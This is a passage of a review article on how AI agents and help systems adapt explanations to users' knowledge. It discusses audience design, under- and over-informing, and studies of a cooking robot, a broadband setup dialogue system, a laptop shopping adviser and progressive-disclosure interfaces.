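# Adapting an AI agent's explanations to what the user knows: gains, costs and the risk of leaving out too much

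## What it means to fit an explanation to what someone knows

An adaptive explanation is one whose content or level of detail a computer system changes to suit the person receiving it. People do this in conversation. A mechanic names the faulty part to another mechanic, but tells the car's owner what the part does. Designers of AI agents (programs and robots that choose their own actions) have tried to make them do the same. A cooking robot from 2006, for example, treated novices and experts differently. Such a system needs a user model, which is its estimate of what the person knows and, in some designs, of their attention, workload or trust.

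Suppose a program controls the heat pump in a rented house. On cold, damp mornings, ice forms on the outdoor unit, and the program melts it by running the pump in reverse for a few minutes, which makes the vents blow cool air. The program might send a heating engineer this message: "Defrost cycle, about 8 min. Supply air down to 16 °C." It might send a tenant who has never lived with a heat pump this one: "The air will feel cool for about eight minutes. Ice has formed on the outdoor unit, which is normal in this weather, and the system is melting it. Please leave the heating on."

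The tenant's version adds a cause, a reassurance and an instruction, but drops the technical term and the temperature. Adding definitions, reasons or examples is elaboration. Abstraction means leaving out details or grouping them so that the explanation draws fewer distinctions, as when "cool" covers both 16 °C and 10 °C. Two systems can therefore "adapt to novices" in opposite ways, one by relying on elaboration, which gives novices more than experts, and the other by relying on abstraction, which gives them less.

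### Learning what the recipient knows

The heat-pump program could ask whether the tenant has lived with a heat pump before. This takes a moment of the tenant's time, and the answer is only as good as the tenant's judgement of their own knowledge. The program could instead infer knowledge from behaviour, such as the words someone types into the help screen, or assume it from experience, such as a job title or the number of months someone has used the system. Assuming takes none of the user's time, but it can lead the program to overestimate what an engineer who has spent twenty years on gas boilers knows about heat pumps.

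People, at least, can infer what someone knows from the words that person uses. In *What's in a Name?*, Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus (2016) trained two people until they knew every creature in an invented role-playing game, then had 32 novices play and talk with them. Players always met some levels of the game before others, so a novice who used a name from a late level probably knew the earlier names too. The trained experts used their partners' choice of words to estimate more accurately what those partners knew. In a second experiment, people drew similar conclusions when a partner gave a name together with a description, which speakers tend to do when they are unsure whether the other person knows the name.

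Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus review the dispute over how far speakers keep track of each other's knowledge. Some psychologists hold that people start from their own knowledge, an error known as the curse of knowledge, and correct themselves only after a misunderstanding. Others find that speakers take the listener's knowledge into account from the start. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus suggest that starting from one's own knowledge may be rational, since people mostly talk to others who resemble them. That argument is much weaker for a programmer who writes messages for thousands of strangers.

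### Audience design and common ground

Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, gave the name "audience design" to the way speakers shape each utterance for particular listeners. What a speaker can safely leave out depends on common ground. *Common Ground* uses the term for the knowledge, beliefs and suppositions that two people hold mutually, and credits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker with introducing the technical notion in 1978. Both people must know a thing, and each must have grounds to think that the other knows it. In Clark and Murphy's example, Anne mentions to Pierre "the man you met yesterday". Pierre met many men yesterday, but Jacques is the only one they both know he met, so he concludes that she means Jacques.

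Clark and Murphy name three sources from which people work out their common ground: membership of the same community, having experienced something together, and having taken part in the same conversation. A machine has rough counterparts to all of them. The heat-pump program might know that the recipient is a heating engineer, that a warning light is on in the room where the recipient stands, and that it sent an explanation of defrosting last Tuesday. (Whether the person read Tuesday's message is another matter.)

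Listeners rely on the speaker to have taken account of what they know. Clark and Murphy describe an experiment in which a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his budget director, David Stockman, whom far fewer people would recognise. When he asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", the students answered about Reagan. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 people took him to mean Reagan. The students worked out whom he meant from what he seemed to expect them to know, which Clark and Murphy call reasoning from the design assumption. If people make the same assumption about a machine, a tenant who reads no warning may conclude that there is nothing to warn about.

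Audience design also affects how general a description should be. Clark and Murphy note that people usually call a spaniel "the dog", because "the animal" is too vague to be useful and "the spaniel" suggests that the breed matters. But speakers need the narrower word for a penguin, because "the bird" might imply that it can fly and sing. A general description can therefore mislead even when every word is true, if it creates expectations that the particular case does not meet.

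*Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, a review, describes how the speaker puts more effort into planning the message so that the two people together need less effort to understand each other. The reduction can be large. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had pairs of people refer to the same figures repeatedly. One pair needed 54 words and six turns to identify a figure on the first trial, 11 words and two turns on the third, and four words and two turns on the sixth. A newcomer at the sixth trial would presumably not have understood the shortened description.

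### Telling too little and telling too much

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation is normally a cooperative effort and that speakers expect each other to follow certain maxims. His maxim of quantity has two parts: "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and do not make it more informative than that. He compared this to helping someone mend a car. If the job needs four screws at this point, the helper should hand over four, not two or six.

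Under-informing means leaving out something that the recipient does not know and needs in order to decide correctly. Whether an omission counts therefore depends on the person. Suppose the heat-pump program leaves out the sentence "Please leave the heating on." The engineer loses nothing, because he would never interrupt a defrost cycle. The tenant feels cold air, decides that the heating has failed and switches it off, so the ice does not melt. Experts can be under-informed too. If the program leaves out the temperature, the tenant will not miss it, but the engineer can no longer tell an ordinary defrost from a fault.

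Over-informing means telling people what they already know or do not need, which takes up their time or attention. Grice was unsure that it broke any rule, conceding that one could say it merely wastes time. But he also saw that the extra information can raise side issues, and that hearers may be misled because they look for a point in it. For example, an engineer who reads a careful explanation of ice on the outdoor unit might wonder whether this ice is unusual. Grice had fewer doubts that saying too little is a fault. He wrote that someone who quietly breaks a maxim will in some cases be liable to mislead. Readers can't tell from a short explanation alone whether it leaves out something they need.

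Research on teaching gives another reason to worry about explaining too much. Worked examples, in which the learner studies a problem together with its step-by-step solution, help beginners more than solving problems unaided. As learners gain knowledge, this reverses and they do better with open problems. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts. The usual explanation is that beginners lack organised knowledge of the subject and the guidance substitutes for it, whereas experts have to reconcile the guidance with what they already know, which uses up working memory. One weakness of this explanation is that many of the studies measure mental load by asking learners how hard the task felt. Researchers have also found the reversal in studies that don't rely on this explanation, so motivation may play a part. The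 effect concerns people who are trying to learn a skill, so whether it also applies to someone reading two lines from a robot in the middle of a job needs testing.

Under-informing and over-informing describe how an explanation fits its recipient, while soundness and completeness describe how it fits the system being explained. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrowed the second pair of terms from formal logic. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. The researchers tested explanations of a program that recommended songs using 100 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on features such as loudness and tempo. To lower soundness, they explained a recommendation as though a single test on a single feature had determined it. To lower completeness,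 they showed the listener only five of the 15 people with similar taste whose habits the program had used, and left out the overview of how the program worked.

Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to their recommendations, each with one of four versions of the explanations. Those whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness understood the program best, and completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. Those given complete but heavily simplified explanations trusted their explanations least. Each version had only four or five people, so these findings are qualitative.

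The distinction between completeness and soundness matters for adaptation because a knowledgeable user can often fill in from memory what an incomplete explanation leaves out. Low soundness is harder to repair because the user has been told something false.

### Measuring whether an explanation worked

Researchers judge adaptive explanations by several outcomes, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Communication efficiency compares understanding or task success with the time, words, turns or questions it took. The falling word counts reported by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark are one such measure. Objective understanding is the recipient's score on questions or tasks with right answers. Explanation satisfaction is the recipient's rating of the explanation on a questionnaire.

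Mental workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration. Kulesza and colleagues added up those three ratings to estimate the mental workload of attending to the explanations.

An explanation for a supervisor, someone who can override an agent's decisions or must make some of them, should also be judged by whether the supervisor steps in when the agent is wrong and holds back when it is right. A supervisor may need a detail that an onlooker could do without.

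Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, and Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether it can stand in for the others. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the age at which a person or a married couple should file for Social Security, the American state pension, to collect the most money over their lifetimes. Few of the participants knew the task. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group of 63 got only the answers. Another 63 also got placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no new information, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The last 63 got the answers with actionable explanations, which gave a reason they could use again, for example that this person will live long, so filing later pays more because the monthly payments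 are higher. All three groups then did ten new cases without help, for bonus pay.

On the test, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best filing age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those given placebic explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant. The difference between actionable explanations and none was not (p = 0.073), although the actionable group earned significantly more bonus pay than either of the others. The abstract's claim that this group outperformed both others on objective measures is therefore a little too strong. Placebic explanations were no better than none on either measure.

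People who had learned something useful from the agent's explanations and people who had learned nothing from them were about equally satisfied with the agent. Shymanski and colleagues asked both groups to rate their satisfaction on a seven-point scale and tested whether the two averages lay within half a point of each other. They did, though only just by the usual standard (p = 0.048). The score may mostly reflect how much people liked the agent, because two of the three statements behind it were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it, and only one mentioned the explanations.

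Other ratings in the same survey were more closely related to performance. People who said that the explanations had helped them understand, or that the practice had prepared them, tended to make smaller errors (correlations of −0.32 and −0.39). But these ratings reflected how well each person had done and did not differ significantly between the groups, so a researcher with only the questionnaires could not have told which explanations were empty. Experts may judge explanations better than laypeople do, and Shymanski and colleagues cite some evidence for this, but hardly anyone in their sample claimed to be an expert.

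## A cooking robot and a broadband help system that adjust to novices and experts

In 2006, Torrey, Powers and colleagues tested whether a robot should speak differently to cooking experts and novices. Their robot chef could either name a cooking tool or explain it in detail. A baker needs only the name "bench scraper", but someone who has never made bread may not know which object that is, though they could probably find it if told to look for a flat steel blade with a handle along one edge.

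In the first experiment, the detailed explanations improved the exchange of information between the robot and novices but made no difference to the exchange with experts. This is probably because an expert can find the tool from either wording, while a novice who hears an unfamiliar name has to ask or guess. The extra detail didn't make the exchange worse for experts, although the expertise reversal effect suggests that it might. Perhaps a sentence about a kitchen tool is too short to strain anyone's memory.

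The second experiment added incentives for speed and accuracy. Explanations again helped novices and made no difference to experts' information exchange. This time, however, experts found the robot that used tool names more effective, more authoritative and less patronising than the one that explained the tools.

Torrey and colleagues suggest that people may be more sensitive to social relations with robots when they are under task or time pressure. Part of the explanation may be that an unnecessary description takes up the listener's time when they are being rewarded for speed. A cook who hears a whisk explained can also work out what the speaker expected them to know, as the students did in Clark and Murphy's photograph experiment.

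In their abstract, Torrey and colleagues report that adaptation improved information exchange for novices and improved opinions of the robot among experts who had a reason to hurry. Some later papers credit the study with more general gains in satisfaction and task performance, perhaps because they also write that adaptation "has consequences for both task performance and social cohesion".

These results suggest that treating a novice as an expert is worse than treating an expert as a novice, because the novice misses information they need, while the expert is annoyed but can still do the job. If a robot can't tell whether someone is a novice or an expert, and the explanation is short, it should probably explain.

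The 2006 experiments examined what to say to people whose cooking knowledge the researchers had already established. In a 2007 follow-up, Torrey and colleagues looked at how a robot might judge for itself when someone needs more detail. The robot could elaborate when the person looked at it or was slow to make progress with the task. Elaborating after delays reduced the number of questions people asked but did not significantly reduce the number of wrong tools they chose. Responding to gaze brought no clear benefit. People look up and slow down for many reasons besides needing more detail, and a delay doesn't show which word caused the trouble.

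### Choosing between a name and a description

A question is a more specific sign of what a person knows. If someone asks what an Ethernet cable is, they almost certainly don't know the term, and they may not know related terms either. In *Adaptive Generation in Dialogue Systems Using Dynamic User Modeling*, Janarthanam and Lemon (2014) built a spoken help system that used such questions to estimate a person's technical vocabulary.

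The system talked people through setting up a home broadband connection. Each person wore a headset and had a phone socket, a desktop computer and a box containing cables, a modem and other parts. The set-up took 16 steps and involved 13 objects, and the system could refer to each object by a technical name or by a description. Technical names are short but useless to people who have never heard them, while descriptions can be long but most people can follow them. For example, the system could call the broadband filter "a small white box that has two sockets and a phone plug". It could also mix the two in one sentence and tell someone to plug the broadband cable into the small white box.

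A hidden human operator listened to each person and recorded what kind of reply they gave, such as an acknowledgement or a question about a name. The program then chose what to say next and which words to use. Using a human operator kept speech recognition errors out of the test.

Janarthanam and Lemon counted people as knowing a term if they could point to the right object when they heard it. An "expert" in this study could therefore know all 13 names without knowing what a broadband filter does. The results are about helping people find the right object, as the task required, and don't show whether anyone understood the connection they had set up.

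For each of the 13 names, the program's user model recorded whether the user knew it, didn't know it, or hadn't yet shown either way, which was the state of all 13 at the start of a conversation. Using a technical name in an instruction also tested whether the user knew it. If the program said "Ethernet cable" and the user asked what that was, it marked the name as not known. If the user responded appropriately to the instruction, it marked the name as known.

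Earlier systems instead asked people at the start whether they were experts or novices, or stopped during the conversation to ask whether they knew a particular term. Janarthanam and Lemon thought a large subject would need too many such questions. But their own method can also annoy people, because a novice must hear some unfamiliar terms before the program detects that the novice doesn't know them.

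A more serious problem is that people don't always ask. From 12 recorded conversations, Janarthanam and Lemon estimated that someone who didn't know a name would ask about it 85% of the time if it was one of the harder ones, but only 15% of the time if it was one of the easier ones. The rest of the time, people might carry on and do the wrong thing. If someone plugs in the wrong cable and says "OK, I did that", just as they would if they had plugged in the right one, the program will record that they know the name.

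### Training the program on simulated users

Janarthanam and Lemon used reinforcement learning to teach the program when to use each kind of wording. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to higher rewards. They had doubts about writing rules instead, because rules become hard to write when there are many objects, and about having the program imitate human experts, because experts often misjudge what beginners know.

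Training takes thousands of conversations, and the program at first chooses its words at random, which would frustrate real people. So the researchers built simulated users. They first recorded six people using a version of the system that only gave names and six using a version that only gave descriptions. They also tested which names these 12 people and five others knew, and grouped the 17 results into five typical profiles. The simulated novice knew one of the 13 names, the expert knew all of them, and three intermediate users knew some.

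Each simulated user asked questions at the rates estimated from the recordings. After one mention of an unfamiliar name, the user had a 55% chance of learning it. After two mentions, or an answer to a question about the name, the user always learned it. Simulated users never had trouble with a description, because nobody in the recordings had asked about one. A dozen people is a small sample to support this assumption, and it would be unsafe in a house with three small white boxes, where a description could fit more than one.

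The program trained on about 5,000 conversations with the novice, the expert and one intermediate user. The researchers kept the other two intermediate profiles back to see how it would cope with people unlike those it had trained on. At the end of each conversation, the program received a reward called adaptation accuracy. For each object, the researchers calculated the share of mentions in which the wording suited the user, meaning a name if the user had known it at the start and a description otherwise. They then averaged these shares over all the objects:

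adaptation accuracy = (sum of the shares for each object) ÷ (number of objects)

If the program mentions the Ethernet cable four times to someone who doesn't know the term, once by name and three times by description, the share for that object is 0.75. Each object counts equally, however often it is mentioned, because misidentifying a single part can spoil the whole set-up.

The list of 13 names with three possible marks each can take 3¹³ forms, or about 1.6 million, far too many to try one by one. The program therefore calculated a score for each choice from a weighted sum:

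Q(s, a) = θₐ(1)s(1) + θₐ(2)s(2) + … + θₐ(26)s(26)

Here *s* is the current user model, written as 26 zeros and ones. Two of them belong to each name, one for evidence that the user knows it and one for evidence that the user doesn't. The action *a* is either naming or describing a particular object, and each θ is a weight showing how much one piece of evidence counts for or against that action. The program picks whichever action has the higher score. During training, it adjusted the scores after each choice using a standard rule called SARSA:

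Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket compares the old score with the reward *r* just received plus the score of the next choice, *a′*, in the new state, *s′*. The learning rate α sets how far the score moves, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A choice that earns no reward itself can get a high score because it leads to better choices later.

This is how the program came to use technical names early in a conversation, though nobody had programmed it to test people's vocabulary. An early name that a novice didn't know tended to prompt a question, which helped the program choose suitable words for later objects. The program also learned which names go together. If someone asked what an Ethernet cable was, it described the Ethernet light and socket without waiting for more questions.

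The reward counts an unfamiliar name for a novice and an unnecessary description for an expert as equally bad. Janarthanam and Lemon concede that it is hard to say whether the two should have the same weight, and call the measure an initial one. The cooking robot experiments suggest that the weights should differ. The reward also depends only on what the user knew at the start. A user who has just learned the term "Ethernet cable" from an answer no longer needs the description, but the program still gets full marks for repeating it.

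Janarthanam and Lemon compared the trained program with four sets of hand-written rules, running 200 simulated conversations with each, split evenly among the five types of user.

| How the program chose its words | Adaptation accuracy | Estimated time | Share of unknown names learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always described | 46% | 7.4 min | 0% |
| Used names until the first question, then described every new object | 62% | 7.5 min | 30% |
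| Used names for six turns, then assigned the user to one of the five profiles | 72% | 8.2 min | 49% |
| Named every object at first, then described those the user had asked about | 75% | 9.2 min | 97% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 80% | 8.1 min | 63% |

The trained program chose suitable words most often, but it wasn't the fastest. The program that always used descriptions took the least time because it caused no questions, but it taught the simulated users nothing. That may matter if users later have to tell a help desk which cable is loose. The slowest program in the table would have been the best choice for a designer who cared most about teaching.

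Janarthanam and Lemon later wrote a cleverer set of rules, which started with all the profiles as possibilities and ruled them out one by one as the user responded. With all five profiles, these rules did about as well as the trained program (77.5% against 80%, not a significant difference). With only the three profiles used in training, they fell to 67%. For one type of intermediate user not among those three, they scored 43% and the trained program 84%. The trained program's advantage was therefore in handling unfamiliar mixtures of knowledge. For novices, who most needed descriptions, both versions of the rules did somewhat better than the trained program, at 84% and 82% against 77%.

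### What real users gained

For the test with real people, Janarthanam and Lemon recruited 38 university students and had usable data from 36. Nineteen used the trained program. The other 17 used the program that named every object first and described an object only after the user asked about it. At the start, the two groups knew a similar number of the names, on average 7.45 and 7.33.

The experiment tested whether predicting which words a person won't know works better than waiting for the person to ask. Both programs adapted, so it didn't compare adapting with not adapting.

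Prediction worked better. The trained program chose suitable wording 84.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the simpler one. People using it finished in an average of 6.98 minutes instead of 7.86 and made 99.5% of the connections correctly, compared with 84.7%. All three differences were statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. These gains were for people following instructions. A later experiment with people supervising a firefighting robot did not find a similar gain.

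The difference in correct connections matters more than the 53 seconds. Users of the simpler program could get a description of any object by asking, but they still got about 15% of their connections wrong. The recordings suggest that this is because people sometimes act on a guess when they don't know a term. A system that gives a short explanation and offers more on request relies on people to notice that they have misunderstood, and some won't. The trained program could describe an object before the user asked about it, because the user had already asked about something related.

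But the earlier recordings also give a reason to doubt that the trained program was much better than a system that doesn't adapt. The six people who had heard only descriptions made 98.3% of their connections correctly and took 6.86 minutes, almost exactly the same as users of the trained program. The comparison isn't fair, because the group was tiny and knew more of the names to begin with (8.5 on average). Still, it fits the simulations, in which describing everything was the quickest method. A test with real users that included a descriptions-only group would have shown whether 5,000 training conversations achieved more than never using jargon.

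It is harder to explain why the six people who had heard only technical names also made 98.3% of their connections correctly. They knew fewer names at the start than the people who later used the simpler adaptive program, who got 84.7% right. Both versions answered questions about names, and the adaptive one should, if anything, have been easier to follow. With groups of six and 17, chance may explain some of the difference. That possibility also makes the size of the improvement in the main test less certain than readers might assume from its p-value (0.0006).

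Users barely noticed the difference between the two programs. Janarthanam and Lemon first reported the evaluation in *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2010), where they claimed that people rated the trained program significantly better. In their 2014 article, they found no significant difference in any of the ratings. The overall averages were 3.35 and 3.1 on a four-point scale (p = 0.058). On whether the system had adapted very well to them, users of the trained program gave an average rating of 3.58, and users of the simpler one gave 3.41.

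Each person had used only one of the programs, so they had nothing to compare it with. Someone who has wired a modem wrongly may also not realize that better instructions would have prevented the mistake. But people in this experiment filled in the questionnaire after learning how well they had done, and they still didn't rate the simpler program significantly lower. As with the Social Security explanations that Shymanski and colleagues tested, a researcher who had relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed most of the effect.

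Janarthanam and Lemon suggest extending the method from single words to whole instructions. The system could tell an expert to connect the modem to the computer with the Ethernet cable, and tell a novice which end goes into which socket. Or it could ask an expert to "ping" the modem (send it a short test message), and take a novice through opening a command window and typing the address. They didn't test this, and it would be harder to do safely, because users can ask about an unfamiliar name but may not realise that a short instruction has left out a step they need.

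## A laptop adviser that gives novices and experts the same extra explanation

The main test of the broadband system did not show whether adapting explanations works better than explaining everything to everyone. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026) came closer to an answer in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, where they gave novices and experts the same messages from a shopping adviser and compared how the two groups rated them.

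The 251 participants, who lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, imagined that their laptop had stopped working. In a text chat, a scripted adviser called Cleo asked what they would use a new one for, then what they wanted in a display, memory, storage, processor and graphics chip. Cleo classed each person's needs as basic (such as web browsing) or advanced (such as video editing) and recommended fixed values to match, without showing anyone an actual laptop.

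Before the chat, participants rated their knowledge of laptops from 1 to 7. Schott and colleagues classed people who chose 4 or lower as novices and the rest as experts, a cut-off they set in advance because it had split an earlier sample roughly in half. They then randomly assigned each person to one of four message formats, with 30 to 35 novices and 30 to 35 experts per format. The table paraphrases what someone with basic needs read about memory.

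| Format | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Values only | Look for 8 to 16 GB of RAM. |
| Values and category | Look for 8 to 16 GB of RAM, which is entry-level to mid-range. |
| Values and explanation | Look for 8 to 16 GB of RAM. This is the working memory, which lets a laptop run several programs together without slowing down. |
| Combined | Look for 8 to 16 GB of RAM, which is entry-level to mid-range. This is the working memory, which lets a laptop run several programs together without slowing down. |

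The explanation is an elaboration. The category is closer to an abstraction because it sorts many possible values into three classes, though the adviser gave it in addition to the exact figures.

### What novices gained

After the chat, participants rated several statements from 1 to 5, including whether the adviser had given them the right amount of information and whether they had learned anything new about laptops. People whose messages included categories or explanations also rated how much these helped them understand the recommendation. The average ratings were as follows.

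| | Values only | Values and category | Values and explanation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: appropriate amount | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.91 |
| Novices: learned something | 2.86 | 2.87 | 3.73 | 3.97 |
| Novices: extra text helpful | not asked | 2.97 | 3.88 | 4.20 |
| Experts: appropriate amount | 3.26 | 3.25 | 3.69 | 3.96 |
| Experts: learned something | 2.87 | 2.86 | 3.14 | 3.20 |
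| Experts: extra text helpful | not asked | 4.04 | 4.14 | 3.92 |

Novices said they learned more when the messages included explanations than when they gave only values, whether the explanations appeared alone (p = 0.013) or in the combined format (p = 0.003). They also found explanations more helpful than categories (p = 0.042), and the combined format more helpful still (p < 0.001 against categories). The values-only group didn't rate helpfulness, so these ratings can't show that any kind of extra text is better than none.

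Novices rated the combined format significantly higher for amount of information than the format with values only (p = 0.032) and the format with values and categories (p = 0.002). The second difference was large, with a Cliff's delta of 0.48. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random person from one group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other, minus the chance of the reverse.

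Categories alone did little for novices. Someone who doesn't know what RAM does gains little from learning that 16 GB is mid-range. Experts found the categories much more helpful than novices did (4.04 against 2.97, p = 0.001), presumably because they knew what was being classified. A coarser description is therefore not always easier for a beginner to use.

Schott and colleagues recommend the combined format as the default, but most of its benefit seems to come from the explanation. Novices never rated the combined format significantly higher than explanations alone. The case for also including the categories rests on the combined format's higher averages.

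The participants' comments fit the ratings. When Schott and colleagues asked what further information would have helped, 60% of novices in each of the two formats without explanations mentioned confusion about technical terms or what a component was for. In the combined format, which gave a sentence of explanation per component, 34% still did. Across all the formats, 53 of the 125 novices answered "I don't know" when asked how accurate the recommendations were, compared with 13 of the 126 experts.

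### Whether the extra text bothers experts

Schott and colleagues expected experts to prefer the values alone, in line with the expertise reversal effect. But none of the experts' ratings differed significantly between the formats (p = 0.177 for the amount of information, 0.721 for learning and 0.785 for helpfulness). They concluded that designers of product advisers should build one interface for everyone and shouldn't hide the extra information from experts.

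If they are right, much of the work of adapting explanations is unnecessary for tasks like this one. But a non-significant difference can also mean that a study was too small to detect a real one, and 30 or so experts per format is a small group. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result and estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles wrongly treat it as a sign that there is no effect. Schott and colleagues write in their conclusion only that they did not detect a significant negative impact on experts, but in their abstract they go further and suggest that the extra information did not detract from the experts' experience.

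An equivalence test could have supported the stronger claim. In this kind of test, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether they can rule out differences at least that large (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). Shymanski and colleagues ran one on their satisfaction ratings.

A single interface can suit both groups as long as experts don't mind the long messages much more than the short ones, and the averages suggest that they don't. Experts gave the combined format their highest average for amount of information, learning, relevance and trust, the four ratings for which Schott and colleagues report an average in every format. For helpfulness, its average was slightly the lowest of the three reported. Experts rated the combined format 0.70 points above the values-only format for amount of information, almost as large a gain as the novices' 0.81. A rough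 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 points. Because this comparison was picked from many after the fact, it is weak evidence that experts preferred more text, but it makes a strong dislike of the combined format unlikely in this group.

The group may not have been very expert, though. Schott and colleagues relied on self-ratings, and cite earlier studies in which these correlated with tested knowledge. In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025) found only a weak correlation. They collected 515 conversations in which people used a chat assistant to find a particular product, such as a laptop or a bicycle. The participants had first rated their own knowledge of that kind of product and then judged 30 factual statements about it. Self-rated novices found the right product 44.4% of the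 time and self-rated experts 36.4%. When participants were grouped by test score, experts did slightly better than novices, at 40.4% against 35.9%. These gaps could be due to chance, and the test was clearly not a strong predictor of success either. The weak correlation matters more for the laptop study than these success rates do.

If some of the self-rated laptop experts knew little, they may have welcomed the explanations, and their responses may have hidden the annoyance of people who knew a lot. The comments show some sign of this. Among self-rated experts, 23% of those who saw values with categories mentioned confusion about terms or components, as did 16% of those who saw only values. This also weakens the case for adaptation, because a system that relied on these self-ratings would have withheld explanations from people who wanted them.

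The study was also limited to measuring perceptions. No one took a test or chose a laptop, so the novices' higher ratings for learning don't show that they understood more or would have bought a more suitable laptop. Schott and colleagues didn't report whether the longer messages slowed experts down.

The extra text was also very short. In the original wording, the combined recommendation for memory has 28 words and the values-only version has five. If the other components were similar, an expert had to read a little over 100 extra words in the whole conversation, and could skip most of them. A listener can't skip a spoken explanation in the same way, which may be one reason hurried experts found the cooking robot patronising. People might also react differently to a page instead of a sentence, or to seeing the same sentence every working day.

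### A case where the better version depended on knowledge

Kostric, Balog and Gadiraju have also published evidence against giving everyone the same version. For *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (2025), they recruited 30 computer science students to find research papers with a chat assistant. They assigned some students computing topics and others physics topics, so familiarity depended mainly on the subject and not on how students saw themselves. One style of assistant was brisk and kept offering suggestions through buttons, while the other was slower and more polite, and explained the student's keywords before recommending papers.

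A language model scored the papers that students saved on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant), and an expert checked the scores. In physics, the average was 1.15 with the explanatory style and 0.66 with the brisk one. In computing, the brisk style averaged slightly higher, at 1.30 against 1.17. The effect of style depended significantly on the subject (p = 0.010), although the reported statistics imply that this test covered only 24 of the students.

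This supports tailoring, but a designer who could build only one version should still choose the explanatory style. Students scored 0.13 points lower with it in a familiar subject and 0.49 points higher in an unfamiliar one. The styles also differed in pace and politeness, so the explanations may not be the only cause of these differences.

In one condition, Kostric and colleagues let students switch between the styles. This condition had the best average in physics (1.25) and the worst in computing (1.12). Students always did it last, after practising with the assistant twice, so it's hard to say how much the choice itself helped.

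### Putting further detail behind a click

Schott and colleagues suggest another way to let users decide how much detail they see, though they didn't test it. An adviser would give everyone the category and a one-sentence explanation, and put further detail in an expandable message or a box that appears when the user points at a term.

Interface designers have long used progressive disclosure, which shows more only when the user asks for it, to keep advanced controls out of beginners' way. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed using it for explanations after studying a program that rated the mood of people's writing. One participant pressed a button to see how the program had reached its rating, looked at the highlighted words, and then tried to press the button again for more. In their proposed design, the first press would bring up a sentence about the method,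 the second would show the words that most affected the rating, and later presses would reveal more of the model and its data. They did not test this design.

An adviser that gives everyone a short explanation, with more on request, doesn't have to guess what the user knows. If an adaptive adviser mistakes a novice for an expert, it leaves out the sentence about RAM, and the novice may never learn that there was one. With the same explanation for everyone, an expert has a sentence to skip and a novice may need an extra click. Schott and colleagues point out that this design also copes with uneven knowledge. Someone who understands storage but not graphics chips can open the message about graphics chips and ignore the one about storage, whereas a single label of "novice" or "expert" would be wrong about one of the two topics.

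But users now have to judge when they need more explanation, and some don't ask for it, as happened with the simpler broadband program. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for checking whether algorithms are fair, describes participants who ignored the explanations they could open by hovering and clicking, and went back to a general information page when unsure. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) reports a pilot study for a tutoring program in which users preferred explanations that opened automatically to ones they had to request with a button.

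Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, compared two versions of software that explains warnings about possible security flaws in code. In the old version, users chose a beginner, intermediate or advanced level, and a language model rewrote the whole explanation to match. The new version gave everyone the same short explanation, with definitions they could see by hovering and an optional section of expert detail.

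Twenty-four people used both versions and rated the new one more usable, at 85.0 out of 100 against 77.3 (p = 0.011). They correctly judged whether a warning was real 53% of the time with the new version and 46% with the old one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.59). Most people had time for only two or three warnings per version, so Johnson and colleagues call this result uninformative and do not conclude that the versions are equally good. The new version also used an AI agent that read the project's code before explaining a warning, so the layout alone may not explain the higher usability score.

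Six of the 16 people with usage logs opened the optional section, 12 times in all. Johnson and colleagues infer that the short explanation was usually enough, but it could equally mean that people didn't know what they were missing. Counting clicks can't show which interpretation is right, because people click both when they are curious and when they are confused. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, click counts did not correlate with how well participants understood the tool.

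The same 16 people made much more use of the definitions. Twelve displayed definitions a total of 149 times, though some of these may have been accidental. Readers notice a word they don't know, so it's safe to show its definition only when they click. The heat-pump program could also let a tenant click to find out why ice forms, but "Please leave the heating on" has to be in the part everyone sees, because a tenant wouldn't know to look for it.

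## A board-game tutor that updates its picture of the learner during the explanation

Human teachers respond to pupils' questions, but they also watch for signs of confusion. They put a point another way if a pupil frowns and move on if the pupil nods. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (Robrecht-Hilbig, Kowalski and Kopp, 2026) describes a program that tries to do the same while explaining a board game.

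The program, SNAPE-PM, teaches Quarto, a board game for two players who take turns placing pieces. Each tries to complete a line of four pieces that share a feature, such as height or colour. Unusually, each player chooses the piece the other must place. The program explains the game through short messages in a speech bubble. During each message, the learner can click a happy or an unhappy smiley, type a question, or do nothing.

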